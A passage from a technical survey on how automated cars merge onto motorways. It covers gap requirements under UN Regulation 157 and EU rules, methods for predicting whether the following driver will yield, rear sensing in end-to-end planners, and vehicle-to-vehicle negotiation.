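Rules based on the worst case may prevent a car from merging at all. Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, using NGSIM data from US Highway 101. They calculated the total gap an automated car would need between leader and follower if the leader braked to a stop while the follower accelerated, and compared it with the gaps in the recordings. They also calculated the gap needed in an easier case, in which only the leader brakes.

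| Time | Speed of traffic | Observed gap | Gap needed, worst case | Gap needed, only the leader brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50–8:05 | 13.3 m/s | 43 m | 94 m | 52 m |
| 8:05–8:20 | 11.4 m/s | 36 m | 84 m | 46 m |
| 8:20–8:35 | 9.7 m/s | 27 m | 76 m | 41 m |

Shetty and colleagues conclude that planning for the worst case is not feasible here and that a car that doesn't do so has to rely on predictions, which will sometimes be wrong. They propose radio communication so that the cars can agree on who goes first. They concede that fitting it to every vehicle would take considerable time and money and would expose the cars to attack.

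Much of the shortfall comes from the follower's assumed reaction time. Shetty and colleagues use 2.5 s, a figure from American road design that covers about 95% of drivers. If the reaction time is 1 s and all the vehicles drive at the same speed, their worst-case formula gives roughly 41, 36 and 32 m, which is close to the observed gaps. In the running example, raising the RSS response time from 1 to 2.5 s increases the safe distance from 166 to 267 m. Whether a guarantee rules out merging therefore depends largely on how slow a driver it has to cover. With a reaction time of 1 s, the automated car can merge in this traffic, but the guarantee no longer covers followers who react more slowly.

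The problem is also limited to busy roads. About a third of drivers on the German ramps had no follower within 200 m, so even the 166 m gap from RSS would not have kept them from merging.

Defenders of formal rules argue that a proof avoids the long driving tests otherwise needed to show that a car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show statistically that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Pek and colleagues add that a car can often recover when other vehicles break the proof's assumptions. They simulated about 60 million lane changes that had passed their test and then made other vehicles misbehave, for instance by cutting into the same gap. About 20 million became unsafe, and the car avoided a collision in all of them by braking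 or steering away.

Recordings show that most human drivers make room for a merging car. This supports the argument for looser rules, which is that a planner that ignores such reactions will wait for gaps that never come. But a rule that counts on a reaction fails with the minority who drive past instead. Naumann and colleagues offer a better approach for merges where there is room to turn back. The merging car prompts the follower to make room, then waits to see it react before depending on it. At motorway speeds this doesn't help much because the follower closes in too fast, and the merging car gains more by accelerating first.

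The mathematics does not determine the parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a trade-off between caution and keeping traffic moving: if drivers had to allow for unlimited braking by the car in front, they would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow. The researchers argue that regulators should set reasonable values, because the values define what one driver may assume about another.

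## What do vehicle regulations require towards traffic behind?

Regulators have already set such values for one kind of automated car. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway until they ask the driver to take over. Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve each type of vehicle with such a system. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

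That version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains a numerical rule for the gap behind. In the running example, it requires a lag gap of 47 or 58 m. This is much less than the 95 to 166 m that MOBIL, RSS and the other research rules require, but a 40 m gap is still too short.

### The limit on the follower's braking

Under the main rule, in paragraph 5.2.6.7, the merging car must aim not to make a faster follower slow down at all, particularly if the lane change is not urgent. If the traffic makes some braking necessary, the follower must not have to brake harder than 3.0 m/s², starting after a set delay. The distance between the two cars must also never fall below the distance the merging car travels in one second.

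The delay starts when the merging car's front tyre crosses the line. It is 0.4 s if the merging car has already been moving sideways for at least a second with the follower's full width in view of its sensors. Otherwise it is 1.4 s, for example when a van behind on the ramp hides part of the follower. Presumably, if the merging car can detect the whole of the follower, the follower's driver can also see the merging car drifting towards the line, and so has 1.4 s to react, including the second before the tyre reaches the line.

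These conditions give a formula:

required lag gap = closing speed × delay + closing speed² ÷ (2 × 3.0) + merging car's speed × 1 s

| Part of the gap | With a 0.4 s delay | With a 1.4 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lost before the follower brakes | 11 × 0.4 = 4.4 m | 11 × 1.4 = 15.4 m |
| Lost while the follower brakes | 11² ÷ 6 = 20.2 m | 11² ÷ 6 = 20.2 m |
| Left between the cars | 22 × 1 = 22 m | 22 × 1 = 22 m |
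| Lag gap required | 46.6 m | 57.6 m |

With a 40 m gap, the follower would have to brake at about 4.4 m/s² after the shorter delay to leave 22 m between the cars. After the longer delay, it would have to brake at 23 m/s², which no car can do.

The calculation must also account for any acceleration by the merging car. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² from the moment it crosses the line, the required gap falls to about 42 or 49 m, so a 40 m gap is still slightly too short. Accelerating on the ramp first does not make this gap sufficient, because the follower keeps closing in and is only 10 m behind by the time the speeds match.

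If the vehicle behind is travelling at the same speed as the automated car or slower, the gap at the start of the manoeuvre must be at least the distance that vehicle travels in one second, which is 33 m at 33 m/s. The Highway Code advises twice that distance, so an automated car can comply with the regulation and still leave the driver behind too close by the Code's standard.

### If the merging car has to brake

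The regulation requires a smaller gap than RSS does, partly because it does not require room for an emergency stop immediately after entry. If the merging car entered at 22 m/s and immediately braked at 8 m/s², and the follower braked just as hard one second later, they would need a lag gap of about 71 m to avoid a collision.

Under the regulation, the merging car must not brake harder than 2 m/s² while changing into a regular traffic lane, and the gap calculation must include any such braking. If the car slows from 22 to 18 m/s in the first two seconds, the required gap rises from 47 to about 58 m, even with the shorter delay. If the follower still has too little room at the end of the lane change, the merging car must not brake any harder for at least two more seconds.

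Both limits have an exception for an imminent collision, and the two-second limit has another for keeping a sufficient distance from the vehicle ahead. If the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the merging car could therefore still brake hard in front of the follower. The limits prevent unnecessary braking, but a planner also has to leave enough room ahead of the merging car.

### Vehicles that the sensors have not detected

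A fast vehicle may be approaching from beyond the range of the rear sensors. If the system detects no vehicle in the target lane, the manufacturer must therefore calculate the gap as if there were one at the edge of that range. The calculation assumes that this vehicle is travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower, and uses the shorter delay.

At 160 km/h, or 44.4 m/s, this vehicle would close on the merging car in the example at 22.4 m/s. It would gain 9 m during the delay and 84 m while braking, and a gap of 22 m must remain. The rear sensors therefore need a range of about 115 m. The table gives the range for other speeds and limits.

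| Merging car's speed | Limit of 100 km/h | Limit of 120 km/h | Limit of 130 km/h or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m/s | 86 m | 128 m | 153 m |
| 22 m/s | 61 m | 94 m | 115 m |
| 28 m/s | 42 m | 65 m | 80 m |
| 33 m/s | 36 m | 49 m | 59 m |

A slow merging car needs a much longer rear sensor range than a fast one. With a range of 80 m, a car could enter at 22 m/s where the limit is 100 km/h, but not where it is 120 km/h. The calculation uses the sensors' actual range, so the minimum entry speed rises when rain or dirt shortens that range.

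The UNECE regulation sets minimum ranges for the forward sensors, from 46 m for systems limited to 60 km/h up to 150 m at 130 km/h. It sets no minimum directly for the rear sensors; the manufacturer declares their range and the approval testers check it. The gap rule then determines what the car can do with that range.

The 160 km/h cap is a weakness on roads where people drive faster. If the merging car enters at 22 m/s when a vehicle doing 200 km/h is 115 m behind, that vehicle would have to brake at about 7 m/s² after the 0.4 s delay to stay 22 m away. This is more than twice the permitted rate.

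A change adopted in 2025 may reduce this risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, it allows regular lane changes only on roads where the system can judge and cope with the speed of approaching vehicles. It also restricts lane changes by heavy buses and lorries to roads where the target lane has a speed limit for every category of vehicle. This suggests that regulators had roads without a general speed limit in mind. The wording for cars leaves more to judgement, since a manufacturer with longer-range sensors could argue that its system can handle faster traffic.

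The system must also judge whether a vehicle in the lane beyond the target lane might move into the space the automated car intends to enter, using evidence such as that vehicle's indicator and motion. Near merging lanes, if the system cannot read the indicator of a vehicle approaching in that farther lane, it must treat the vehicle as already being in the target lane.

### What the follower's driver has to do

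The formula assumes that the driver behind holds a steady speed, notices the merging car and then brakes. It does not account for a driver who looks away or speeds up to close the gap. The remaining distance still provides some protection. With a lag gap of 47 m, a follower that brakes at 3 m/s² can start up to 2.4 s after the merging car crosses the line and still avoid contact. That is about 3.4 s after the sideways movement began, longer than the 2.5 s that Shetty and colleagues allow. If the merging car stays at 22 m/s, a driver who does nothing will hit it after 4.2 s.

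A follower may refuse to yield, as more than a quarter did at the congested Chinese ramp. The regulation limits how hard the follower would have to brake, but unlike the method of Naumann and colleagues, it doesn't require the merging car to confirm that the follower has begun to respond. The merging car may abandon the manoeuvre and steer back into its own lane if traffic allows.

The regulation expects much more of an automated car when it is the follower. If a slower vehicle cuts in and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the TTC exceeds this value:

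closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 11 m/s, the result is 1.27 s, or about 14 m. An automated car must therefore cope with a 14 m gap when it is following, but must leave at least 47 m for the car behind when it merges. The difference makes sense because the manufacturer knows how quickly its own car reacts but not who is driving the car behind.

### What the manufacturer decides

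The numerical limits leave several decisions about the planner's design to the manufacturer. The system may begin the lane-change procedure, which includes indicating and moving towards the line, when enough space is available or "expected to become available shortly". The manufacturer has to decide how the system predicts this and how confident the prediction must be. It also has to decide when a lane change is urgent enough to justify making another road user brake, and when the car should abandon the attempt.

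The approval authority's testers assess these choices, but some of the requirements are hard to measure as worded. A lane change must not force an approaching vehicle to "unreasonably decelerate", and it must be predictable and manageable for other road users. An emergency swerve across a line must not force another vehicle to decelerate "unmanageably", but that rule gives no figure.

A planner that models only the leader could not satisfy the gap rule, because the calculation needs the follower's distance and speed. A planner that assumes the follower will yield could satisfy it if the assumed braking is no more than 3 m/s². The regulation therefore rules out the worst errors without requiring a good prediction of what a particular driver will do.

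### Looser limits when the car has to stop

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, or a serious failure occurs, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop. The car may have to change lanes to reach a safer place. For that lane change, the system must aim to keep the braking of the vehicle behind within 3.7 m/s² instead of 3.0 m/s².

The delay can fall to zero if the automated car has indicated for at least three seconds before crossing the line and moved sideways for at least one second, with the follower's full width in view. The distance left between the cars remains one second of travel, but can fall to half a second if the car moves towards the hard shoulder or a lane for slower traffic. If the follower is equally fast or slower, the initial gap falls from one second to 0.7 seconds.

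At the speeds in the running example, the required gap would be as little as 38 m when moving into a faster lane, or 27 m when moving towards the hard shoulder. A 40 m gap, too short for an ordinary lane change, could therefore be allowed. Accepting more risk is reasonable when the alternative may be a car stopped in live traffic, but the follower gets less room and may not know why.

### Priority and joining a motorway

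Meeting the 3.0 m/s² limit does not give the merging car priority. Regulation 157 requires the system to obey the country's traffic rules, including any that require it to give priority to other road users. The limit applies only where there are no more specific rules. In Britain, for example, the Highway Code advises joining drivers to give priority to traffic already on the motorway.

Under the regulation, a merging car should avoid making vehicles behind it brake. If it cannot, it should cause only moderate braking.

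The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) explicitly applies the lane-change parameters of Regulation 157 to joining a motorway. It covers fully automated vehicles, including those that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and they must also adapt their speed to the traffic flow when they enter the motorway. The merging car in the running example would therefore have a second problem, because it is 11 m/s slower than the traffic.

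The European Commission sets a separate rule for a vehicle that turns into a road and merges with priority traffic. The priority traffic should not have to decelerate, and the TTC must never fall below a threshold based on braking of 3 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 s. Regulation 157 has the same braking limit, and its longer delay is close to this reaction time.

A manufacturer may use values other than these if it documents its assumptions, supports them with data from vehicles in service, and demonstrates that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules, mainly for automated parking, but left the requirements for lane changes and motorway entry unchanged.

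### Systems that a driver supervises

Most cars with assisted lane changing fall under other regulations. UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering equipment, including functions that steer the car on command. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which support steering and speed together and correspond to Level 2. Under both regulations, a human driver remains responsible for the car.

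According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), Regulation 79 sets specific requirements for each use, while Regulation 171 allows a wider variety of functions and relies on more general methods of assessment. The manufacturer declares its system's design, and the assessment combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents with track tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in use.

Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to design the system so that any lane change it starts follows traffic rules. If the driver starts the lane change, the system assists without ensuring that the manoeuvre complies. UNECE acknowledges that full compliance may not be achievable because rules vary between countries, and relies on the driver to comply where the system does not.

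When merging, the driver therefore has to check the lag gap even if the system chooses when to enter. UNECE warns that the better such a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. After many good lane changes, a driver may not check the mirror before the next one. The regulation requires systems to monitor the driver's engagement, but it states that they can detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally disengaged.

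### The new regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 UN agreement. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will be adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object.

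The new regulation differs from Regulation 157, which sets fixed limits. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the road.

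Britain has proposed guidance on how to interpret the draft's requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an automated vehicle would not violate the requirement just by using an on-ramp where others must adapt their speed. The guidance doesn't specify how much adaptation is reasonable.

Regulation 157's limits may also apply to fewer systems in future. A proposed amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the new regulation. Their manufacturers could still use 3.0 m/s² as a benchmark in the safety case, but would no longer have to. They could instead use a better model of the follower than a fixed delay and braking rate, though the result would then depend more on how critically the authorities examine that model.

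### The United States

Regulation 157 does not bind manufacturers in the United States, which is not a party to the 1958 agreement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking approval for each type. The UN has therefore prepared a parallel global technical regulation that can work with either system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the global regulation also uses a safety case and does not prescribe a single performance threshold.

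The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a consultation on the topics on 31 July and plans to publish draft chapters one by one before combining them.

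## How can the follower's behaviour be predicted?

Regulation 157 assumes that every follower reacts the same way, braking moderately after a fixed delay. A real follower may already be slowing to make room, or may be about to speed up. A predictor uses what the merging car can measure to estimate what the follower will do. Predictors range in complexity from one line of arithmetic to neural networks.

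### Constant speed and car-following

The simplest predictor uses only the follower's position and speed, and assumes the speed will not change. In the running example, it forecasts a lag gap of 40 − 11t metres after t seconds if the merging car also keeps its speed. This works well over a fraction of a second, but the error grows with the square of time. A follower that brakes at 1 m/s² is half a metre behind its forecast position after one second and 8 m behind it after four. If it accelerates at the same rate, after four seconds it is 8 m closer to the merging car than forecast.

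A car-following model can also predict braking, but the planner has to identify which vehicle the driver is responding to. In the example, the gap between the follower and the leader is about 105 m. If the follower's driver responds only to the leader, the IDM predicts braking of 0.3 m/s². If the driver already responds to the merging car, the IDM predicts an impossible 22 m/s², as in the MOBIL test, while the corrected version of the model predicts 3.7 m/s².

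*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) gives each driver a cooperation level. A cooperative driver starts following the merging car before that car has changed lanes, while an uncooperative one keeps following the leader. The merging car can measure the follower's position and speed, but it has to infer the cooperation level from how the follower moves.

### Working out whether the follower will yield

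Many planners reduce the problem to two classes. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies the other driver's intention as yielding or passing, and its car changes lanes only once that driver shows an intention to yield. Since early evidence is weak, a planner can keep a probability and revise it after each observation with Bayes' rule:

new belief = (old belief × Y) ÷ (old belief × Y + (1 − old belief) × N)

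Here Y is the probability of the observed movement if the follower is going to yield, and N is its probability if the follower is not.

Suppose the merging car initially assigns a 50% probability to the follower yielding. Over the next half second, the follower slows at about 0.5 m/s². Drivers who mean to yield often do this, but others also slow for traffic further ahead, so the likelihood of this slowing might be 60% if the driver means to yield and 20% if not. Half a second later, the follower speeds up slightly, which is unlikely for a driver who is yielding.

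| Observation | Y | N | Calculation | Belief that the follower yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| Slows slightly | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) | 75% |
| Speeds up slightly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 ÷ (0.075 + 0.125) | 37.5% |

The second observation outweighs the first, so a planner that committed to merging at 75% would be moving in front of a driver who will probably not make room.

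The starting belief also matters when there is time for only a few observations. If the car had started from 73%, the share of followers who let a car in at the congested Chinese ramp, the same two observations would have left it at 62%. *Lane-change Intention Estimation for Car-following Control in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be. Their system predicts whether a neighbouring car will cut in. It calculates how probable that car's recent movements are under a model of lane changing and under a model of lane keeping, then compares the ratio of the two probabilities with a threshold. The system treats the two behaviours as equally likely beforehand, but only about 1% of the recorded sequences were lane changes. A ratio of ten in favour of a lane change would mean a 91% probability if both behaviours were equally likely beforehand, but only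 about 10% when lane changes make up 1% of sequences. A high threshold can compensate for this, provided the ratio is not treated as a probability.

A planner can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Sensors may report the follower's speed ten times a second, but ten readings of one pedal movement are not independent observations. Applying the first observation's likelihood ratio of three to each of the ten readings would give odds of 59,049 to 1.

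The likelihoods usually come from a driver model. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) starts with equal probabilities for all intentions, predicts the other car's next movement under each, and then favours the intentions whose predictions were closest to the actual movement. An adjustable allowance for noise limits how much each observation changes the probabilities. If the allowance is small, they may change sharply whenever the driver briefly brakes or accelerates.

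Drivers can also change their minds. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) estimated cooperation levels with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that predict the observed motion well. In simulation, its planner did almost as well as planners that were given the true levels. But the method treats a driver's level as fixed, which makes a late change of mind hard to detect. A 99% belief that the follower will yield would fall only to 95% after the slight speeding up in the table. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives an example of a merge in which the most likely intention changes from aggressive to neutral to cooperative.

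### The Nagoya estimator

Okuda, Suzuki and colleagues had drivers report their decisions in *Quantitative Driver Acceptance Modeling for Merging Car at Highway Junction*, a project of Nagoya University and Toyota. In a driving simulator, 28 people each drove 100 runs along the main lane behind a car travelling at 22 m/s while a computer-controlled car approached on the ramp. They pressed one button on the steering wheel when they decided to accept the merging car and another when they decided to reject it, and they could change their minds. Until they pressed a button, they counted as undecided.

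The estimator controls the merging car and predicts the drivers on the main lane. Its inputs are the distance, relative speed and acceleration between the two cars, the main-lane car's distance to its own leader, the distance to the end of the merging lane, and a measure of the junction's layout. Logistic regression combines them into two weighted sums, A for accepting and R for rejecting, which give the probabilities:

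P(accept) = e^A ÷ (1 + e^A + e^R)

P(reject) = e^R ÷ (1 + e^A + e^R)

The remainder is the probability that the driver is undecided. If A is 2 and R is 0, the probability that the driver accepts is 79%, and the other two states have probabilities of about 11% each.

The model had correctly identified the driver's decision in 95.5% of runs on average by the time the main-lane car reached the start of the acceleration lane. However, each person had a separate model, fitted to their other runs. A merging car on a real road would not have earlier runs from the driver behind it, and the drivers differed in what they responded to. For one driver, distance mattered most for accepting and relative speed mattered more for rejecting. Another paid most attention to distance in both cases.

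Okuda and colleagues therefore used a single average model for prediction when they tested their controller in 10,000 simulated merges, while the individual models drove the main-lane cars. The controller adjusts the merging car's speed to make those drivers' decisions clearer. In 86.9% of runs, by halfway along the 200 m acceleration lane, the average model had confidently and correctly predicted that the driver behind would accept the merge and the driver ahead would not. In the other runs, the car had used half the lane without a reliable prediction. Real drivers would probably be harder to predict, because the simulated drivers followed the same type of equation as the average model.

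The simulated road also allows more time than the running example. The cars are visible to each other for 300 m before the acceleration lane begins, a distance that takes 13.5 seconds to cover at 22 m/s. In the running example, contact is 3.6 seconds away.

### The Carnegie Mellon estimator

In *Interactive Ramp Merging Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Dolan and Litkouhi consider an automated car that is already on the main road rather than merging. This car may become the follower, and it predicts whether human drivers on the ramp will yield to it.

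They use a probabilistic graphical model, which is a diagram of which quantities influence which others. The hidden quantity is the merging driver's intention. The car observes the merging vehicle's recent speeds and estimates how soon each vehicle will reach the merging point. For each possible intention, it adds three terms:

score = α × (speed term) + (arrival-time term) + (prior term)

The speed term, weighted by α, measures how probable each change of speed is under that intention. The arrival-time term measures how well the two arrival times fit the intention, and the prior term reflects how common the intention is. Each term is a logarithm, so adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities, as in the hand-worked update. The car adopts the intention with the highest score.

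The car repeats this for every vehicle on the ramp and finds the last one that it does not expect to yield. It also estimates which vehicles will yield to its leader. If the vehicle it found should enter between the car and its leader, the car follows that vehicle using ordinary adaptive cruise control. Otherwise it keeps following its leader.

Dong and colleagues trained the model on 70% of the ramp recordings from the two NGSIM motorways and tested it by replaying the rest. The controlled car collided in 7.2% of tests. A version that simply followed the nearest vehicle ahead, on the ramp or the main road, collided in 20.0%, and two other methods of estimating behaviour collided in 18.9% and 15.9%. The human drivers in the recordings had no collisions. Some of the simulated collisions may be artificial, because a replayed car cannot brake for a controlled car that behaves differently from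 the original driver, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the 7.2% itself. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives only a yes-or-no answer, predicts no paths and cannot handle noisy measurements.

| | Nagoya | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | the merging car | a car on the main road |
| Predicts | drivers on the main road | drivers on the ramp |
| Method | logistic regression | probabilistic graphical model |
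| Answer | accept, reject or undecided | yield or not yield |
| Data | 28 people in a simulator | recordings of two congested motorways |

An engineer could reverse the Carnegie Mellon model to predict the follower, since a merging car can also measure recent speeds and arrival times. But the probabilities would need new training data, because a ramp driver has to act before the lane ends, while a follower can stay in its lane at the same speed.

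### Predicting several paths

A prediction that the follower will probably yield does not include how much room it will leave, or when. More detailed learned predictors use the recent movements of all nearby vehicles, often with a map, to predict several possible paths and the probability of each.

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that the follower in the running example brakes at 2 m/s² from now on, and 40% that it keeps its speed. If the merging car travels at 22 m/s, then after four seconds a braking follower is 12 m behind it, but a follower that keeps its speed has already hit it. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by probability, puts the follower 5.6 m behind. A planner that used this average would predict no collision, although the model gives a 40% chance of one. Keeping the paths separate avoids this, but the planner then depends on the probabilities being accurate.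 The model can also miss a path that was rare in its training data, such as a driver speeding up to close the gap.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* uses a learned forecast that depends on what the merging car plans to do. In 20 simulated ramp merges, the proposed method had no collisions, while one alternative had two and another had five. That is encouraging, but a method with a true collision rate of 10% would still complete 20 merges without a collision about one time in eight. The cars also averaged only about 2.5 m/s.

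Another approach learns the choice of gap directly. For *Human-Like Decision Making for Automatic Lane Changes at Congested Highway On-Ramp*, Woo, Nishimura and Iwasa (2026) recorded 27 students merging in a simulator and trained a model to estimate the probability that a human would choose each of the five nearest gaps. The 21 inputs include whether a gap is growing or shrinking, which is indirect evidence of yielding. If no gap has a high enough probability, the car waits. However, the main-lane vehicles were scripted to yield a set time after the student indicated, or not to yield at all, so the model learned from followers that were more regular than real ones.

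### What the merging car can see behind it

All these methods need to observe the follower for some time before the merging car commits. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes ramp merging as a decision with a short horizon and only partly observable intentions. High closing speeds shorten the horizon further. In the running example, rear sensors with a range of 60 m detect the follower only 1.8 seconds before it is 40 m behind, while sensors with a range of 100 m detect it 5.5 seconds before.

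*Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026) explains that Regulation 79 sets a minimum distance for assisted lane changes, measured when the car crosses the line. In the running example it is about 47 m, the same as under Regulation 157 with the shorter delay. But if the merging car watches the follower for two seconds and then takes three seconds to indicate and reach the line, the follower gains 55 m in those five seconds, so the sensors have to detect it at about 102 m.

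Small changes in speed also take time to detect. If the speed measurement is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, a follower slowing at 0.5 m/s² takes about a second to change its speed by that much. By then, the gap has shrunk by almost 11 m.

A van behind on the ramp may also hide the follower completely. *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Ioannou and Monteiro, 2020), a report for California's transport department, lets the merging car proceed if its sensors cover the whole required gap and detect no vehicle in it. This fallback is useful because it doesn't require predicting what the hidden driver will do, though the required gap is longer if the follower is fast.

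### Whether end-to-end systems look backwards

Many recent end-to-end planners have no rear view. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SV-WAM*, note that planners trained to forecast future video often use a single front camera to save computing time. They trained versions of their planner with one, three and six cameras. Only the six-camera version had views to the rear. They tested all three on NAVSIMv2, a driving benchmark with scores out of 100.

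| Cameras | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, front | 89.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.9 |
| Three, front-facing | 90.5 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 96.5 |
| Six, all round | 91.0 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 97.8 |

Adding the three other cameras raised the overall score by half a point and left the collision score almost unchanged. These scores average over all kinds of driving, and in most of it the vehicle behind hardly matters, so rear cameras could still help with merging. But a developer who relied on such a score would have little reason to add them.

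The rear images may also lack detail. The planner shrinks each image to 448 by 224 pixels and uses four frames taken half a second apart. If the rear camera had a 70-degree field of view, a follower 1.8 m wide would span about 14 pixels at 40 m and six at 100 m, leaving little detail for judging its speed.

Having the cameras does not guarantee that a model uses them. In *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models that answer questions about video, including some built for driving. They chose clips where the front view alone seemed insufficient, such as merges and lane changes, then repeated the test with only the front camera. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model, the score for tracking objects fell from 42.3 to 15.1, but the score for planning decisions rose slightly, from 97.8 to 98.3.

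Liu and colleagues conclude that models produce plausible driving decisions from general habits rather than from what the cameras show. The planning scores support this, but some of the questions may be too easy to guess. GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, got 76.7 on questions about matching objects between cameras, and 76.5 when it saw only one camera's view. A better test would keep the front view the same, change only the follower's distance or speed, and check whether the model's decision changes.

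### Asking the follower by radio

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication can replace some of this guesswork. Ordinary safety messages contain a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. Ioannou and Monteiro report that they are usually sent ten times a second and have a range of about 500 m. An automated car can use these messages to detect a follower hidden behind a van, but the two cars need to negotiate to establish whether the follower will yield.

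In their proposal, the merging car sends a request with a priority level, which is high for a merge and low for a lane change made only to go faster. Nearby vehicles reply with their size, mass and braking ability, and state whether they are willing to cooperate. The merging car then chooses a gap and names the vehicle that should open it. That vehicle treats the merging car as its virtual leader. The merging car moves over only when its own sensors confirm that the gap is large enough.

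At a closing speed of 11 m/s, a range of 500 m gives the cars about 45 seconds before contact. If the follower is 80 m away when it agrees to yield, it can match the merging car's speed and stay 22 m behind by braking at about 1 m/s². At 40 m, it would need 3.4 m/s² even if it reacted instantly. The message removes the doubt about whether the follower will yield, but the merging car has to send the request early so that the follower has time to yield gently.

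The merging car also checks the messages against its sensors and against a forecast of each vehicle's motion. If one source disagrees with at least half of the others, the car treats that source as faulty. If the radio link fails during the manoeuvre, the car increases its safety distance and relies on its sensors. If the sensors can detect neither the other vehicle nor the whole required gap, the car abandons the merge and warns its driver.

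Cars cannot negotiate if they never establish contact. Woo and colleagues identify this as the common limit of communication-based methods, which need every vehicle to have the equipment. If one car in five had it, an equipped merging car would get no reply from about four followers in five, and their silence would not mean that they refused to yield. A connected car further back might agree to open a gap, but if an unconnected car was 40 m behind the merging car, the merging car would still have to predict what that driver would do.

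## How should a merging car plan when the follower reacts to it?

Without a radio link, the merging car has to predict the actions of a driver who is also watching it. If the merging car stays on the ramp, the follower will probably hold its speed. If the merging car drifts towards the line, the follower may brake, speed up or do nothing. The prediction and the plan therefore depend on each other. Interaction-aware planning handles this by predicting the follower's motion separately for each plan the merging car considers, instead of using one fixed prediction for all of them.

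### Waiting for a gap that never comes

In dense traffic, a fixed prediction can keep a car on the ramp until the lane ends. In the slowest period that Shetty and colleagues studied on US Highway 101, traffic moved at 9.7 m/s with an average gap of 27 m. A planner that requires 1.5 s of space ahead and 1.5 s behind, plus 4.5 m for the car itself, needs about 34 m. If it predicts that everyone will keep their speed, the predicted gap will still be 27 m at the end of the ramp. A follower who slowed by 1 m/s would open the missing 7 m in seven seconds, but the prediction doesn't account for this.

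Allowing for uncertainty makes this worse. If either driver might brake or accelerate at 1 m/s², after four seconds the leader could be 8 m further back than forecast and the follower 8 m further forward. Only 11 m of the gap is then certain to be free, and that distance shrinks as the planner looks further ahead.

Robotics researchers call this the frozen robot problem. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* traces it to planners that predict before they plan, and so leave out the car's influence on other drivers.

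### Counting on the follower to brake

A planner that accounts for its influence on the follower can overestimate that influence. Suppose a planner learns by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), earning 10 points for a merge and losing 1 point for each second of waiting and 1,000 points for a collision. If every simulated follower brakes in time, entering at once earns 10 points however small the gap, so the planner learns to force its way in. If 2% of followers instead fail to react and are hit, entering at once earns 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −10 points, on average, and waiting up to 20 seconds for a safe gap would be better.

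A model can learn the same lesson from recordings of real traffic, though the reason is less obvious. At the congested Chinese ramp, 73% of followers let the merging car in and 27% drove past. In 100 such encounters, the merging drivers would enter ahead of 73 followers and behind 27. A model that learns from these recordings what followers do when a car enters ahead of them would learn that they always make room. But many of those drivers entered because the follower was already making room. An automated car that entered ahead of all 100 followers would also be entering ahead of the 27 who had no intention of yielding.

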